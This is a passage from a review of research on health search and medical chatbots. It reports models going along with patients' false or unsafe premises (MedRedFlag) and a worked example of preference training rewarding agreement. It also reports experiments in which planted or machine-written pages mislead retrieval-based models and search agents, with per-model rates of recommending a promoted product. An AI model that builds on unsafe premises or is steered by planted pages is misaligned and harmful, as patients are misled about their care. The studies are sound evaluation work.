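Fear didn't rise steadily with the share of antivaccination pages, however. Allam and colleagues compared each group with the one that saw none of these pages, using an effect size on which 0 means no difference. It was 0.42 for both the 40% and 100% antivaccination groups, so the smaller share seems to have caused about as much fear as the larger one. Even the group that used ordinary Google, as it was in 2012, had an effect size of 0.32.

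The order of the results may explain this. The researchers always put the antivaccination pages first, so in the 40% group those pages filled the top four places. They made up 52% of the pages this group opened, compared with 40% of the results. People who read from the top would also have seen the worrying claims before any answer to them. The experiment can't separate the effect of the order from the effect of the mix, because the two always changed together.

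People noticed the difference in quality to some extent. They could like or dislike each result, and 83% of their ratings of provaccination pages were likes, compared with 65% for antivaccination pages. But most people in every group said they would recommend the information they had found. Allam and colleagues conclude that readers don't realise how much the selection of results affects them.

### How one page changes a model's answer

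People often stop reading search results after the first few, whereas a language model receives every passage that the retriever selects. One might therefore expect the mix of passages to affect the model's answer, but their order to matter less than it does for a person.

Amirshahi and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the experiment with students, tested this with 27 general health questions and 22 COVID-19 questions from the TREC Health Misinformation Track. Each question had at least one clearly helpful page and one clearly harmful one. In the main experiment, each model answered every question first without a page and then with each of its pages, one page at a time. Another model judged whether the answers were correct. The table shows the results for three of the six models on neutrally worded questions.

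| Model | Topic | No page | One helpful page | One harmful page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | General health | 81.6% | 98.7% | 43.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | General health | 88.9% | 98.2% | 37.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | General health | 70.4% | 97.4% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5 | COVID-19 | 86.3% | 94.8% | 80.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | COVID-19 | 86.3% | 95.3% | 70.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | COVID-19 | 86.3% | 92.8% | 66.2% |

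On general health questions, a single page mattered more than the choice of model. Without a page, the three models' accuracy ranged from 70% to 89%. It rose to 97% to 99% with a helpful page and fell to 36% to 43% with a harmful one. A harmful page cut GPT-5's accuracy almost in half. The students' accuracy fell by a similar proportion, from 43% to 23%, but this is probably a coincidence, because they saw ten results, two of them correct, and could answer "inconclusive".

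Harmful pages had much less effect on the COVID-19 questions. GPT-5's accuracy fell by about six points, which is within the margin of error. Post-training may explain the difference, since the general questions covered subjects such as duct tape for warts and toothpaste for pimples, which have received much less public attention than the pandemic.

The type of page also differed between the topics, since the COVID-19 pages were news articles from the early months of the pandemic and the general health pages came from an ordinary web crawl. A news article that mentions a false claim may be less persuasive than a page written to recommend a remedy. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need harmful pages of the same kind on both topics.

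People had written all of these pages. Misleading pages written by software could do far more damage. When GPT-5 was given the most damaging kind, only 2.6% of its answers on general health were correct.

### Changing the order and the mix

Amirshahi and colleagues tested order and mix only on GPT-4.1. They first gave it one helpful page and one misleading page together, in both orders. Adding the helpful page made the answers much more accurate than with the misleading page alone, and the order made little difference. In one test, the question's wording favoured the correct answer and the misleading page was the worst kind of machine-written page. Accuracy was 1.7% with the misleading page alone, 39.1% when the helpful page came first, and 45.0% when it came second.

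In each of the three examples the researchers report in detail, GPT-4.1's accuracy was 6 to 8 points higher when the helpful page came last. The students in the earlier experiment also seemed to give more weight to the last page they read. But the margins of error for GPT-4.1 overlap, so the difference in its accuracy may be due to chance.

The researchers then copied the eight-to-two mix from the experiment with students. They gave GPT-4.1 ten passages, eight from one side followed by two from the other. With eight helpful passages, it often answered every question correctly. With eight misleading ones, its accuracy depended on the kind of passage. Among the machine-written kinds that the researchers report in detail, accuracy on general health questions was 26% with one kind and 4% with another, even though the questions were worded in favour of the correct answer. On COVID-19 questions,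 accuracy ranged from 25% to 94%.

These percentages come from very few answers. They match scores out of 23 for general health and out of 16 for COVID-19, so 4% is probably one correct answer. The pages in the majority also always came first, so order and mix changed together, as they did in the study by Allam and colleagues. The mix is the more likely cause, because order had so little effect when GPT-4.1 read two pages.

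Ranking still matters because it can change the mix of pages a model reads. In another test, a re-ranker (a program that re-orders retrieved passages) picked ten passages for each question from the whole collection. Machine-written pages made up about three-quarters of the documents on general health but supplied 94% of the passages it picked. Given those passages, GPT-4.1 answered only 13% of the neutrally worded questions correctly. The collection contained far more machine-written pages than an ordinary search would find, so the 13% is a poor guide to accuracy in everyday use.

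### When retrieval pays

If helpful pages improve a model's answers and harmful ones make them worse, there must be some share of harmful pages at which retrieval stops being worthwhile. Suppose that a model receives one page per question and that a share p of these pages is harmful, while the rest are helpful. GPT-5's expected accuracy on general health questions, in per cent, would be

A(p) = 98.7(1 − p) + 43.4p = 98.7 − 55.3p

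Without a page, GPT-5 scored 81.6%. The two are equal when

p = (98.7 − 81.6) / 55.3 ≈ 0.31

Retrieval would therefore help GPT-5 as long as fewer than about 31% of the pages were harmful. For GPT-4.1, the same calculation gives (98.2 − 88.9) / (98.2 − 37.7), or about 15%. GPT-4.1 did better than GPT-5 without a page, so it had less to gain from a helpful one, and it lost more from a harmful one. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the most to gain, and its break-even point is about 44%. More knowledgeable models may need search results with fewer harmful pages for retrieval to help, unless they also become better at rejecting those pages.

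Fernández-Pichel and colleagues found that 10% to 15% of search results gave a wrong answer. If 15% of retrieved pages are wrong, the formula gives GPT-5 an accuracy of about 90%, well above its score without a page. GPT-4.1 would score about 89%, almost exactly its score without a page.

The calculation is only illustrative, and the break-even points are very uncertain because GPT-5's 81.6% comes from 27 questions. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 66.7% to 96.3%. The break-even point would be 58% harmful pages at the lower bound and 4% at the upper bound.

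The formula also leaves out most of what happens in a real search. Many pages give no answer, and these might neither help nor harm. Amirshahi and colleagues picked pages from the two ends of the TREC scale, so ordinary pages, whether correct or wrong, may have a smaller effect. Chatbots usually read several pages, and a correct page can partly offset a wrong one.

Wrong pages also probably cluster on certain questions. If a model would get those questions wrong anyway, harmful pages do little extra damage, and the true break-even point is higher. But if it would have answered them correctly from memory, retrieval does harm on questions where the model didn't need help. We can't tell which is the case from the average share of harmful pages.

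In an early experiment, ChatGPT answered less accurately when its prompts included evidence, much of it wrong, than when it saw only the question. Zuccon and Koopman (2023), in *Dr ChatGPT, tell me what I want to hear*, gave it supporting evidence in some prompts and contrary evidence in others, regardless of which side was right. About half of its errors with the evidence were on questions it had answered correctly without it, and the evidence rarely corrected a wrong answer. The newer models that Amirshahi and colleagues tested made much better use of helpful pages, but harmful pages could still mislead them.

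### Models that search more than once

All of these experiments gave a model a fixed set of pages. Many newer chatbots can search again, open more pages and compare them, so they could in principle check a suspicious claim before repeating it.

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, found that putting one false article at the top of GPT-5's first search results cut its accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%. They built four invented worlds, with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, and wrote questions about them that a model couldn't answer from memory. GPT-5 could search and read almost without limit, and the true articles were all still available. But it averaged only 6.6 searches and page openings per question, compared with 6.5 without the false article, and it remained highly confident in its answers.

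People who used the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, so the questions were answerable. That sample was small and came from a single world.

Shah and Ozgur suspect that the models relied too much on the first result, but they didn't test the false article in lower positions. The models may also have used the false article because it addressed the topic directly and in detail, while no true article contained a complete answer and a model would have had to combine several. The same could happen with a little-known remedy if a seller's page answers the question in one paragraph and the evidence against the remedy is spread over several research papers.

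The questions had nothing to do with health, and GPT-5 had no knowledge to check the article against. A false page lowered its score by about 47 points. Amirshahi and colleagues found drops of 38 points on general health and 6 on COVID-19. The experiments differ too much for a strict comparison, but this order is what we would expect if models resist false pages better on subjects they know well.

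Some systems change how they search when the pages they retrieve look unreliable. In the *DeepStress* (2026) tests, researchers made the retrieved documents less trustworthy. Systems built on GPT models then named a particular source or website in their queries more often, apparently to find something more credible. Other systems barely changed their searches. The test questions were general, but a chatbot answering a medical question might similarly add a health agency's name to its next search.

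Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested 13 newer models on 44 questions, a quarter of them about health. They replaced one or three of the ten search results with pages promoting a particular product or service, and counted how often each model recommended that product or service. The table shows results for six of the models.

| Model | One official-looking page | Three sources that agree | All methods |
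|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.4% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2% | 52.3% | 21.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.0% | 45.5% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.3% | 72.7% | 31.4% |

The differences between models are much larger than in the earlier tests with a single harmful page. For the Gemini models, three sources that seemed to agree were far more persuasive than one that looked official. Chen and colleagues examined this further on Gemini 3 Flash, the most vulnerable model, which recommended the product in 39% of cases with one planted source, 55% with two different ones and 77% with three. Repeating the same source or moving the planted pages to the middle or bottom of the list made almost no difference.

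This supports the earlier finding that the mix of pages affects a model's answers more than their order does, though again the researchers tested only one model. It also shows a weakness in counting sources. Agreement is good evidence when the sources are independent, but several sites can repeat a claim from a single origin. If few independent researchers write about a treatment, several clinics might make the same claim about it without intending to deceive a chatbot.

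Health questions may be less risky than these averages suggest, since legal and consumer technology questions were the most vulnerable on average. The planted pages also promoted brands that were unlikely to appear in the models' training data, so the models had little information to check the pages against. They may have more for a familiar remedy such as evening primrose oil. Because the researchers made the first search return the planted pages, the percentages don't measure how often this would happen on the open web.

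The models that did well did so in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 pointed out that some pages might be part of a coordinated effort and answered from the others. GPT-5.4-mini searched less and seemed to rely more on what it had learned in training, which would protect it from bad pages but could also make it miss new evidence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched the most, at 4.9 times per question against 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and still recommended the planted product more often than the other two.

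## Questions that lean towards an answer

Most people who look up a remedy ask whether it works rather than whether it is useless. That wording can affect which pages a search engine finds, and a chatbot can respond to it directly. Microsoft researcher Ryen White studied the lean towards positive answers in *Beliefs and Biases in Web Search* (2013). White collected yes-or-no medical questions and treated two physicians' judgment as the true answer. He had human judges label the search results and used the logs of a large search engine to see what people clicked.

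The search results usually favoured "yes", whatever the physicians had answered. Searchers also preferred positive information more than the physicians' answers justified. Around half of their final answers were wrong.

The lean could come from published research, from the search engine's ranking or from the searchers' own hopes and beliefs. Each of these could affect a chatbot too, but not always in the same way.

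### How far results leaned towards "it helps"

White and a colleague, Ahmed Hassan, turned to treatments in *Content Bias in Online Health Search* (2014), taking their true answers from Cochrane reviews. *Belief Dynamics and Biases in Web Search*, by White and Horvitz, reused the questions and describes how they were collected. White and Hassan searched the logs of more than 10 million Bing users from July to September 2013 for questions that began with words like "can" or "does" and named both the treatment and the condition in a review's title, with the treatment first. This order kept a question about whether colds raise zinc levels from matching a review of zinc for colds. Human judges then checked the matches, leaving 1,342 different questions and 268 reviews.

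White and Hassan each read the summaries of the reviews and agreed on 97.4% of the labels. They classed 45.5% of the reviews as "helps" (about half of these were closer to "might help"), 26.9% as "does not help" and 25.0% as inconclusive. People asked about more treatments that work than treatments that don't, so accurate search results for these questions would lean somewhat towards "helps".

White and Horvitz removed this imbalance by choosing 67 reviews of each kind and one question for each review. Paid judges then read each page that Bing returned and rated how likely the treatment was to work, according to that page, on a scale from 0 to 100.

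| Conclusion of the Cochrane review | Average rating, first result | Average rating, first eight results |
|---|---|---|
| Does not help | 59.0 | 57.1 |
| Inconclusive | 61.3 | 65.5 |
| Helps | 68.3 | 67.9 |

The ratings rose with the evidence, but they were only about 11 points higher for treatments that work than for treatments that don't. On average, someone who read the first eight pages about a useless treatment would have concluded that it probably helps.

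An average of 57 could mean that most pages were only mildly favorable or that strongly favorable pages outnumbered strongly unfavorable ones. If readers had rated every page either 90 or 10, about 59% of the pages on useless treatments would have endorsed them, compared with 72% of the pages on treatments that work. These were ordinary readers, so the ratings also reflect how laypeople understand hedged sentences.

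These figures are from 2013. When Fernández-Pichel and colleagues tested four search engines much later, 80% to 90% of the pages that gave an answer were correct. The two studies used different questions and scoring methods, so the gap doesn't measure how much search has improved, but today's results may not lean as far as Bing's did.

### Published research leans the same way

Some of the lean exists before a search engine ranks anything. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias in Online Health Search* (Hashavit, Wang and colleagues, 2021) examined the medical papers behind 170 treatment questions, most of them from White and Hassan. Physicians who read the Cochrane reviews had judged 70 of the treatments effective, 70 uncertain and 30 ineffective. The researchers retrieved up to about 20 papers per treatment from PubMed, a search engine for medical research, and had people with life science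 degrees read the abstracts.

Of the 1,778 papers, 68% concluded that the treatment could be effective, 17% were undecided and 15% were negative. Only 41% of the treatments were effective according to the reviews. The researchers then took a majority vote of the papers on each treatment, which favoured 14 of the 30 ineffective treatments and 42 of the 70 uncertain ones.

PubMed's ranking may have contributed, since the researchers took the papers it ranked as the best matches. They also dropped 24 questions for which no paper agreed with the Cochrane review, so the majority of papers would probably have agreed with the review less often on the full set. A Cochrane review can reach a different conclusion from most of the papers on a treatment because reviewers weigh the quality of each trial, and the abstracts of a few small, weak trials can all make the treatment sound promising.

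This problem should carry over to chatbots almost unchanged. A model trained on medical papers also learns from the hopeful abstracts, and a chatbot that retrieves five abstracts and reports what most of them found would repeat the majority's mistakes. GPT-4's reply that "some research suggests" evening primrose oil helps with eczema is the kind of answer this process would produce.

The remedy is to weigh the papers, which Hashavit and colleagues did by training a simple classifier on each paper's conclusion, age, citations and journal. The classifier overestimated 13% of the treatments, compared with 35% for the majority vote. A chatbot would need to weigh papers in a similar way, or find a review that has already done so.

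### How the wording of a query affects ranking

White and Hassan also found that particular ranking signals and query words added to the lean, with significant contributions from the words "can" and "help". *Compensating for individualized bias of search users*, a patent by the same two researchers and a colleague (Horvitz, Awadallah and White, 2018), gives a possible reason. People who suspect that acid reflux is causing their back pain typically ask whether it can cause the pain, and rarely whether the two are unrelated. Ranking software may then treat a page that confirms the link as a closer match than one that denies it.

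A shop page titled "Evening primrose oil can help eczema" has all six words of the query "can evening primrose oil help eczema" in its title. The title of the Cochrane review, "Oral evening primrose oil and borage oil for eczema", has four. If the searcher types only "evening primrose oil eczema", both titles contain every word and the shop page loses its advantage. Real search engines use many other signals, so the two missing words wouldn't decide the order on their own, but they would help the shop page rank higher.

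In a patent, Horvitz and colleagues propose that the search engine rewrite such queries. It could replace "help" with "treat", which authoritative pages are more likely to use, or replace "cause" with "and". The patent isn't evidence that Bing did this.

Chatbots that search the web depend on the same kind of matching. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, asked Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity why each of 28 medical procedures is safe, and also why it is dangerous. They compared the two lists of cited pages by dividing the number of pages in both lists by the number of different pages in either (the Jaccard similarity):

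J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two identical lists score 1. The average was 0.16 for Google and 0.31 for Perplexity. If each list had ten pages, about three would be shared for Google and five for Perplexity. Patients worried about a hysterectomy and patients who want reassurance would therefore read answers based largely on different sources.

A question about dangers should bring up some pages that a question about safety doesn't, so a score of 1 isn't the goal. But both patients are probably deciding whether to have the operation, so they need the same information. A chatbot can more easily give them that information than an old search engine could, because it can write its own queries and search for the risks and benefits together.

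### What searchers already believe

Searchers' beliefs affect what they take from the results. White and Horvitz found that people strongly favoured pages that agreed with what they already believed, even when the number and ranking of results were balanced between the two sides. *Belief Dynamics in Web Search*, another of White's studies, used questions such as "is congestive heart failure a heart attack?" and found that searching changed people's beliefs only slightly. When beliefs did change, they were more likely to move towards "yes". People with strong opinions still read some opposing material. In *Navigating the Thin Line*, which covered subjects such as school uniforms, Cau and Tintarev (2024) found that they read more of it when the results were tilted against their view.

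Hashavit and colleagues also gave 117 people short stories about a friend's relative who was considering a treatment, and asked them to use any search engine they liked to find out whether the treatment works. They got 47% of the answers right, overestimated the treatment in 34% and underestimated it in 19%. They answered a plain "yes" for ineffective treatments 29% of the time (56 of 194), but a plain "no" for effective ones only 10% of the time (18 of 189).

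These people had no personal stake in the answer, so wishful thinking probably doesn't explain much of the difference. Some of them trusted hopeful statements on good websites. One participant decided that melatonin treats dementia after reading on the Mayo Clinic's site that it "might help improve sleep" in people with dementia.

In a smaller test, the researchers told participants that the friend had heard the treatment was *not* effective and wanted this confirmed. Participants still typed a few neutral keywords out of habit, such as "melatonin and dementia", so the search engine received no sign of what the friend had heard. Their accuracy didn't change.

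People who use a chatbot are less likely to do this. They can write several sentences about their symptoms, what they think is wrong and what they plan to do. Philipp and White (2017) found that even in short searches, an innocuous difference such as "bad headache" or "severe headache" may hold valuable information. A paragraph contains much more. A mistaken belief mostly affects which results a person opens when they use a search engine, but in a chat it becomes part of the text the model uses to write its answer.

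### Accurate answers that leave out the dispute

Wong and colleagues tested what happens when a query assumes something doubtful. They chose 13 diagnoses that are controversial in the medical literature. For each, they searched for the name alone and then used two wordings that presuppose the condition exists by asking for its symptoms, such as "symptoms of" followed by the name.

| | Name only | Symptoms of the condition |
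|---|---|---|
| Google AI Overviews | 100% | 56% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 69% |

The table shows how often answers mentioned the controversy. GPT-4o labeled the answers, and the researchers spot-checked its labels. With 13 diagnoses and two wordings, Perplexity's 69% is only 18 of 26 answers, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But the drop from 100% appeared in both systems and is too large to dismiss.

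The systems mentioned that the diagnoses were disputed every time someone searched for them by name, so they could clearly retrieve that information. In the symptom searches, they sometimes left out the controversy even though the pages they cited discussed it. Even if every symptom listed was accurate, the list could still give patients the impression that doctors accept the diagnosis.

A search engine would probably have returned some of the same pages for the same query, but someone who opened one could have seen the paragraph about the controversy. When the answers about why a procedure is safe and why it is dangerous did cite the same page, they drew on very different parts of it. One balanced document on double mastectomy could support both answers. Precision at k would count that document as relevant in both cases, so it can't detect this selective use.

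Wong and colleagues also searched for the complications of the 28 procedures. Only 4% of Google's answers and 5% of Perplexity's included any figures on how often complications occur, and 6% and 10% mentioned the benefits of the procedure. A doctor would probably guess that someone who asks about the complications of a breast biopsy wants to know how worried to be. A list without frequencies doesn't tell them that, though it arguably answers the question as asked.

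The study compared the answers with their sources and with what a clinician might say, but didn't test how patients understood them. Both systems have changed since. Perplexity, for example, was then running on a version of Llama 3.1.

### Do models correct a patient's false premise?

*MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) used longer questions from real patients, taken from a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer medical questions. GPT-5 summarised the question each patient had asked and the question the clinician had answered, and flagged the cases where the two differed. This produced 1,103 questions in which the clinician had corrected the patient's assumption and moved on to a more useful question. The posts date from 2013 to 2022, so few are likely to involve AI.

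In an example modelled on these posts, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin has a red, injured toe. She thinks it contains a splinter and asks how to remove it. Foot infections can become serious quickly in people with diabetes, so she needs someone to examine the toe in person. GPT-5's reply included a warning not to remove the splinter herself if the toe was red, followed by instructions for removing it.

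The researchers gave 100 of the questions to five models and scored whether each answer corrected at least one false or unsafe assumption, and whether it went along with the assumption anyway by giving the information the patient had asked for. They repeated the test with an instruction to identify false assumptions first, with a list of the assumptions the clinician had corrected, and with five retrieved passages.

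| Model | Corrected an assumption | Went along with it | Went along, told to look for errors | Went along, given the errors | Went along, with retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% | 72% | 60% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% | 55% | 33% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 74% | 52% | 39% | 52% |
| MedGemma 27B | 71% | 74% | 67% | 40% | 43% |
| Qwen3 32B | 72% | 80% | 56% | 49% | 63% |

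GPT-5's first two percentages add up to 161%, so at least 61 of its 100 answers did both. It was the best of the five at noticing mistakes but no better than most of the others at refusing to build on them. In three of ten answers that physicians examined closely, the correction took up no more than 5% of the text.

The scoring is strict enough that an answer counts as going along with the woman if it sends her to an emergency department but adds a few lines about tweezers. The physicians on the team consider this right because people may skip the warning and follow the instructions. Clinicians would score perfectly almost by definition, since the researchers selected questions that a clinician had redirected. The results therefore show how models behave on a difficult set of questions, but not how much worse they are than doctors in general.

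All five models accepted fewer assumptions when they had retrieved passages, but they also corrected fewer. The correction rate of MedGemma, a Google model adapted for medicine, fell from 71% to 36%. The passages may have led the models to address the general subject rather than the details of the patient's story.

In the most informative test, models received a list of the patient's mistakes. They corrected at least one mistake in 92% to 100% of answers, but still accepted the premise in 33% to 60%. Bad training text or search results can't explain this, because the models had been given the correct information. Research on health search would not have predicted the failure, since it mostly focuses on whether people receive the right information.

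### Matching words and rewarding agreement

Next-word training could produce some of this behaviour. In ordinary text, answers usually accept what the question assumes, and Jia and colleagues found that models supported disputed claims about three times as often when the question presupposed them. Sambara and colleagues suspect that post-training makes the problem worse. Developers generally want helpful answers, but training for helpfulness tends to teach models to answer the question asked, and it often rewards the approval of the person who asked. A patient who wants to remove a splinter may prefer instructions to advice to go to hospital.

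A mild preference of this kind could have a large effect. Suppose that raters compare an answer that goes along with a false premise with one that corrects it, and choose the agreeable answer 60% of the time. A common training method converts such choices into rewards whose difference is

r(agree) − r(correct) = log(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

It then adjusts the model to earn more reward without moving too far from its earlier behaviour. A setting called β controls how far it can move. At the mathematical optimum, training multiplies the odds of agreement by

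exp(0.41 / β) = 1.5^(1/β)

With β at 0.1, this is about 58. A model that had gone along with the premise in 20% of its answers (odds of 1 to 4) would now do so in about 94%. Pretraining on text in which 60% of answers agreed would have taught it to agree about 60% of the time. Actual training stops short of the optimum and rewards other qualities too, so the example shows the direction of the effect but not its size. If the raters were instead doctors who preferred the correction 60% of the time, the same method would almost eliminate answers that go along with the premise.

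Search engines have a weaker version of this incentive because they learn from clicks. White and Horvitz point out that ranking software may come to favour a popular misconception if many searchers choose results that agree with it. But the software can only reorder existing pages, using clicks from everyone who types the same query, while a model can write a new explanation to fit one person's mistake.

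Nobody has shown how much of the problem reported in MedRedFlag comes from the rewards used in preference training. Sambara and colleagues compared finished models, which differ in size, training text and much else. A better test would put the same questions to one model before and after that training.

Experiments that place evidence in the prompt can't settle it either. In Zuccon and Koopman's 2023 test, ChatGPT may have relied on the wrong evidence for reasons other than agreeing with the person who supplied it. Amirshahi and colleagues found that misleading pages could lead a model to the wrong answer even when the question's wording favoured the correct one.

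Other researchers have tested models with requests that no evidence could justify. Wong and colleagues cite earlier work in which models often complied with nonsensical requests, such as writing a letter that recommends Tylenol over acetaminophen. These are the same drug, and if a model can state this when asked, its training text doesn't explain why it writes the letter. Shan Chen and colleagues, who studied these requests, reported in 2025 that extra training on examples made models reject more of them while maintaining their scores on general tests.

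Answering the woman with the injured toe is harder than refusing to write a letter, because she still needs advice. A model trained to challenge users more often might also challenge patients who are right. MedRedFlag contains only questions that called for a correction, so a model that corrected everyone would score very well on it.

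## What people do with the answer

Correct information doesn't guarantee a good decision. In the experiment by Pogacar and colleagues, students still judged treatments wrongly about a third of the time when eight of the ten search results were correct. Someone with a new symptom has a harder task, because they have to describe the symptom, choose among possible causes and decide whether to stay at home, see a doctor or call an ambulance. *CARE-Bench* (2026), which tests chatbots' advice on where to seek care, cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of these, 41% said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider.

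### From a headache to a brain tumour

An early concern about symptom searches was that they frighten people. In *Cyberchondria* (2009), White and Horvitz used the title word for the unfounded worry about a common symptom that people develop as they read search results and web pages. For each of three symptoms, they first counted how often pages mentioned it together with two harmless causes and one serious one. They did this for a random sample of 40 million web pages, the top ten results from Microsoft's search engine, and the top ten from a specialised health search service. The table shows the serious cause's share of the mentions.

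| Symptom and serious cause | Random web pages | Search engine | Health search service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache and brain tumour | 3% | 26% | 0% |
| Muscle twitches and ALS (a fatal nerve disease) | 7% | 50% | 0% |
| Chest pain and heart attack | 15% | 37% | 10% |

About one American in 10,000 develops a brain tumour in a given year. The 26% is a share of mentions among only three causes, so it doesn't estimate anyone's risk, but readers may think it does. In a survey of 515 Microsoft employees, about three-quarters had at least once used the order of search results to judge which illness was more likely, and nearly a quarter did so often or always.

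The search engine's figures are rough because they come from ten pages per symptom. Still, for all three symptoms the results were much more alarming than the web as a whole. A language model's pretraining corpus resembles the random sample more than the top ten results, so a chatbot answering from memory might mention brain tumours less readily than a search engine did in 2009. A chatbot that retrieves pages would again depend on the search ranking. Applying these findings to chatbots is a guess, since the sample came from a human-edited directory of websites and both search engines and training text have changed.

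White and Horvitz then studied 11 months of logs from people who had agreed to share their browsing. Of these people, 8,732 searched for at least one of 12 common symptoms, in 11,158 sessions. The researchers counted an escalation when someone searched for a symptom and later in the same session searched for a serious illness linked to it, or used stronger words such as "severe chest pain". This happened in 5.3% of sessions. In another 7.4%, the person moved on to a harmless explanation, such as caffeine withdrawal for a headache.

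Both figures are too low because the software recognised only the pairs of symptoms and illnesses on its lists. When the researchers read 250 of the remaining sessions, they found escalation in 31%, which would raise the total to about a third of all sessions. That is probably too high, because in some of these sessions the illness came before the symptom or in the same query, as it might for someone who already had a diagnosis. Leaving those out gives about 20%.

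People whose searches escalated viewed 29 pages per session, compared with 16 for those who moved on to a harmless explanation. A larger share of the medical pages they viewed came from university, government and non-profit sites. Reputable pages therefore didn't prevent escalation, perhaps because a thorough page lists the rare causes too. Alternatively, people who were already worried may have read more, but the logs don't record whether someone was anxious or curious.

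In the survey, 71% of the 198 employees who had become more anxious after searching blamed pages they had opened from the results, 32% blamed the results page itself and 11% blamed the order of the results. Asked what was wrong with the pages, 64% chose the mention of serious explanations, 41% chose words such as "fatal" and only 28% chose the reliability of the source. A page that correctly lists tumours as a cause of headaches can still mislead a reader who doesn't know how rarely they cause them. White and Horvitz suspected that worried people's clicks could also push pages about frightening illnesses up the rankings.

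About a quarter of the respondents said that web pages had once worried them enough to make a doctor's appointment, and 73% of this group learned that their fears were unjustified. The other 27% may have been right to go. Only one in ten of the invited employees completed the survey, so people with a bad experience may be overrepresented.

### Does searching help people judge symptoms?

Later studies found that, on average, searching did little harm and brought little benefit. In *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, Levine and Mehrotra (2021) gave 5,000 US adults a short description of a health problem and asked them to imagine that a close relative had it. Participants suggested up to three diagnoses and chose how urgently to seek care (triage). They then searched the internet for an average of 12 minutes and answered again.

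After searching, the share who named the correct diagnosis rose from 49.8% to 54.0%. Triage accuracy stayed at about 74%, and average anxiety stayed at 3.3 out of 5. About 85% kept their original diagnosis, 9.6% changed from a wrong diagnosis to the right one, and 5.4% did the reverse. No comparison group reconsidered the case without searching, so some of the small gain could come from thinking about it for longer.

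In *A randomized controlled trial of online symptom searching*, Martin, Quaye and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 300 patients with new, less urgent symptoms in two Baltimore emergency departments to search Google with its special health features, search it without them, or not search. Patients then listed their three most likely diagnoses. In the three groups, 27%, 28% and 24% of patients respectively matched at least two of their clinician's three, differences well within chance. Searching didn't raise anxiety. The test was weak because the typical patient searched for less than four minutes and nearly half had already looked up their symptoms before arriving. Several of the researchers worked at Google.

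These results suggest that most people keep their first guess after a search, whatever the quality of the pages. They don't rule out cyberchondria, because an average can hide a minority who become very anxious, and people may not worry much about an imaginary relative.

### Chatbots with and without users

A chatbot should do better if the difficulty lies in finding and combining information. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this with 1,298 UK adults in a randomised study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). Three groups each used a different chatbot, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, the last of which searches the web before answering. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site.

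Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right choice for each from five options, ranging from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions to consider for each scenario. Participants chose an option and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers collected 600 responses per group and also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

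| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Named one while talking to a user | Chose the right level of care, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People using these models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies that it did so in up to about 48% of cases. All four groups chose the right level of care about equally often (43% of the time overall) and tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

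The gap between the models and their users is partly due to how they were tested. The models received a full description written by doctors, and an answer counted as correct if any condition it named matched. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model asked for every relevant condition probably named more. The comparison with the control group doesn't have this problem, because people in all four groups answered the same way. But the control group could use a well-known public health website, and chatbot users might compare better in a country without one.

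Alone, the chatbots named a relevant condition 95% of the time on average, but in conversation with users this fell to 69%. The rate for the users' own answers was at least another 34 percentage points lower.

Incomplete descriptions explain much of the loss during the conversation. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts and found that 16 users had left important information out of their first message. Only seven of them added more symptoms later. In a gallstones scenario, one user didn't mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Small omissions could change the advice completely. Two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, all signs of a bleed around the brain. The chatbot told the one who also wrote that the headache had come on suddenly to get emergency care, and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

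Users also had trouble choosing among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions users named at the end, 39% were relevant, so users did little better than picking from the suggestions at random. One participant explained their choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident".

When another model played the patient in place of the participants, it did not reproduce these failures. It named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and its scores across the ten scenarios were unrelated to those of real people. A developer who tested only with simulated patients would therefore get an overly favourable result and would not learn which scenarios confuse people.

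### When the chatbot asks the questions

The three models date from 2024, and newer ones have more medical knowledge. That may not help if users leave out the same details. Doctors draw out such details by taking a history, which often provides most of the information needed for a diagnosis. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study in which the diagnosis reached from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final one for 66 of 80 patients. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026) concludes that chatbots must get much better at asking for details that patients don't know are relevant.

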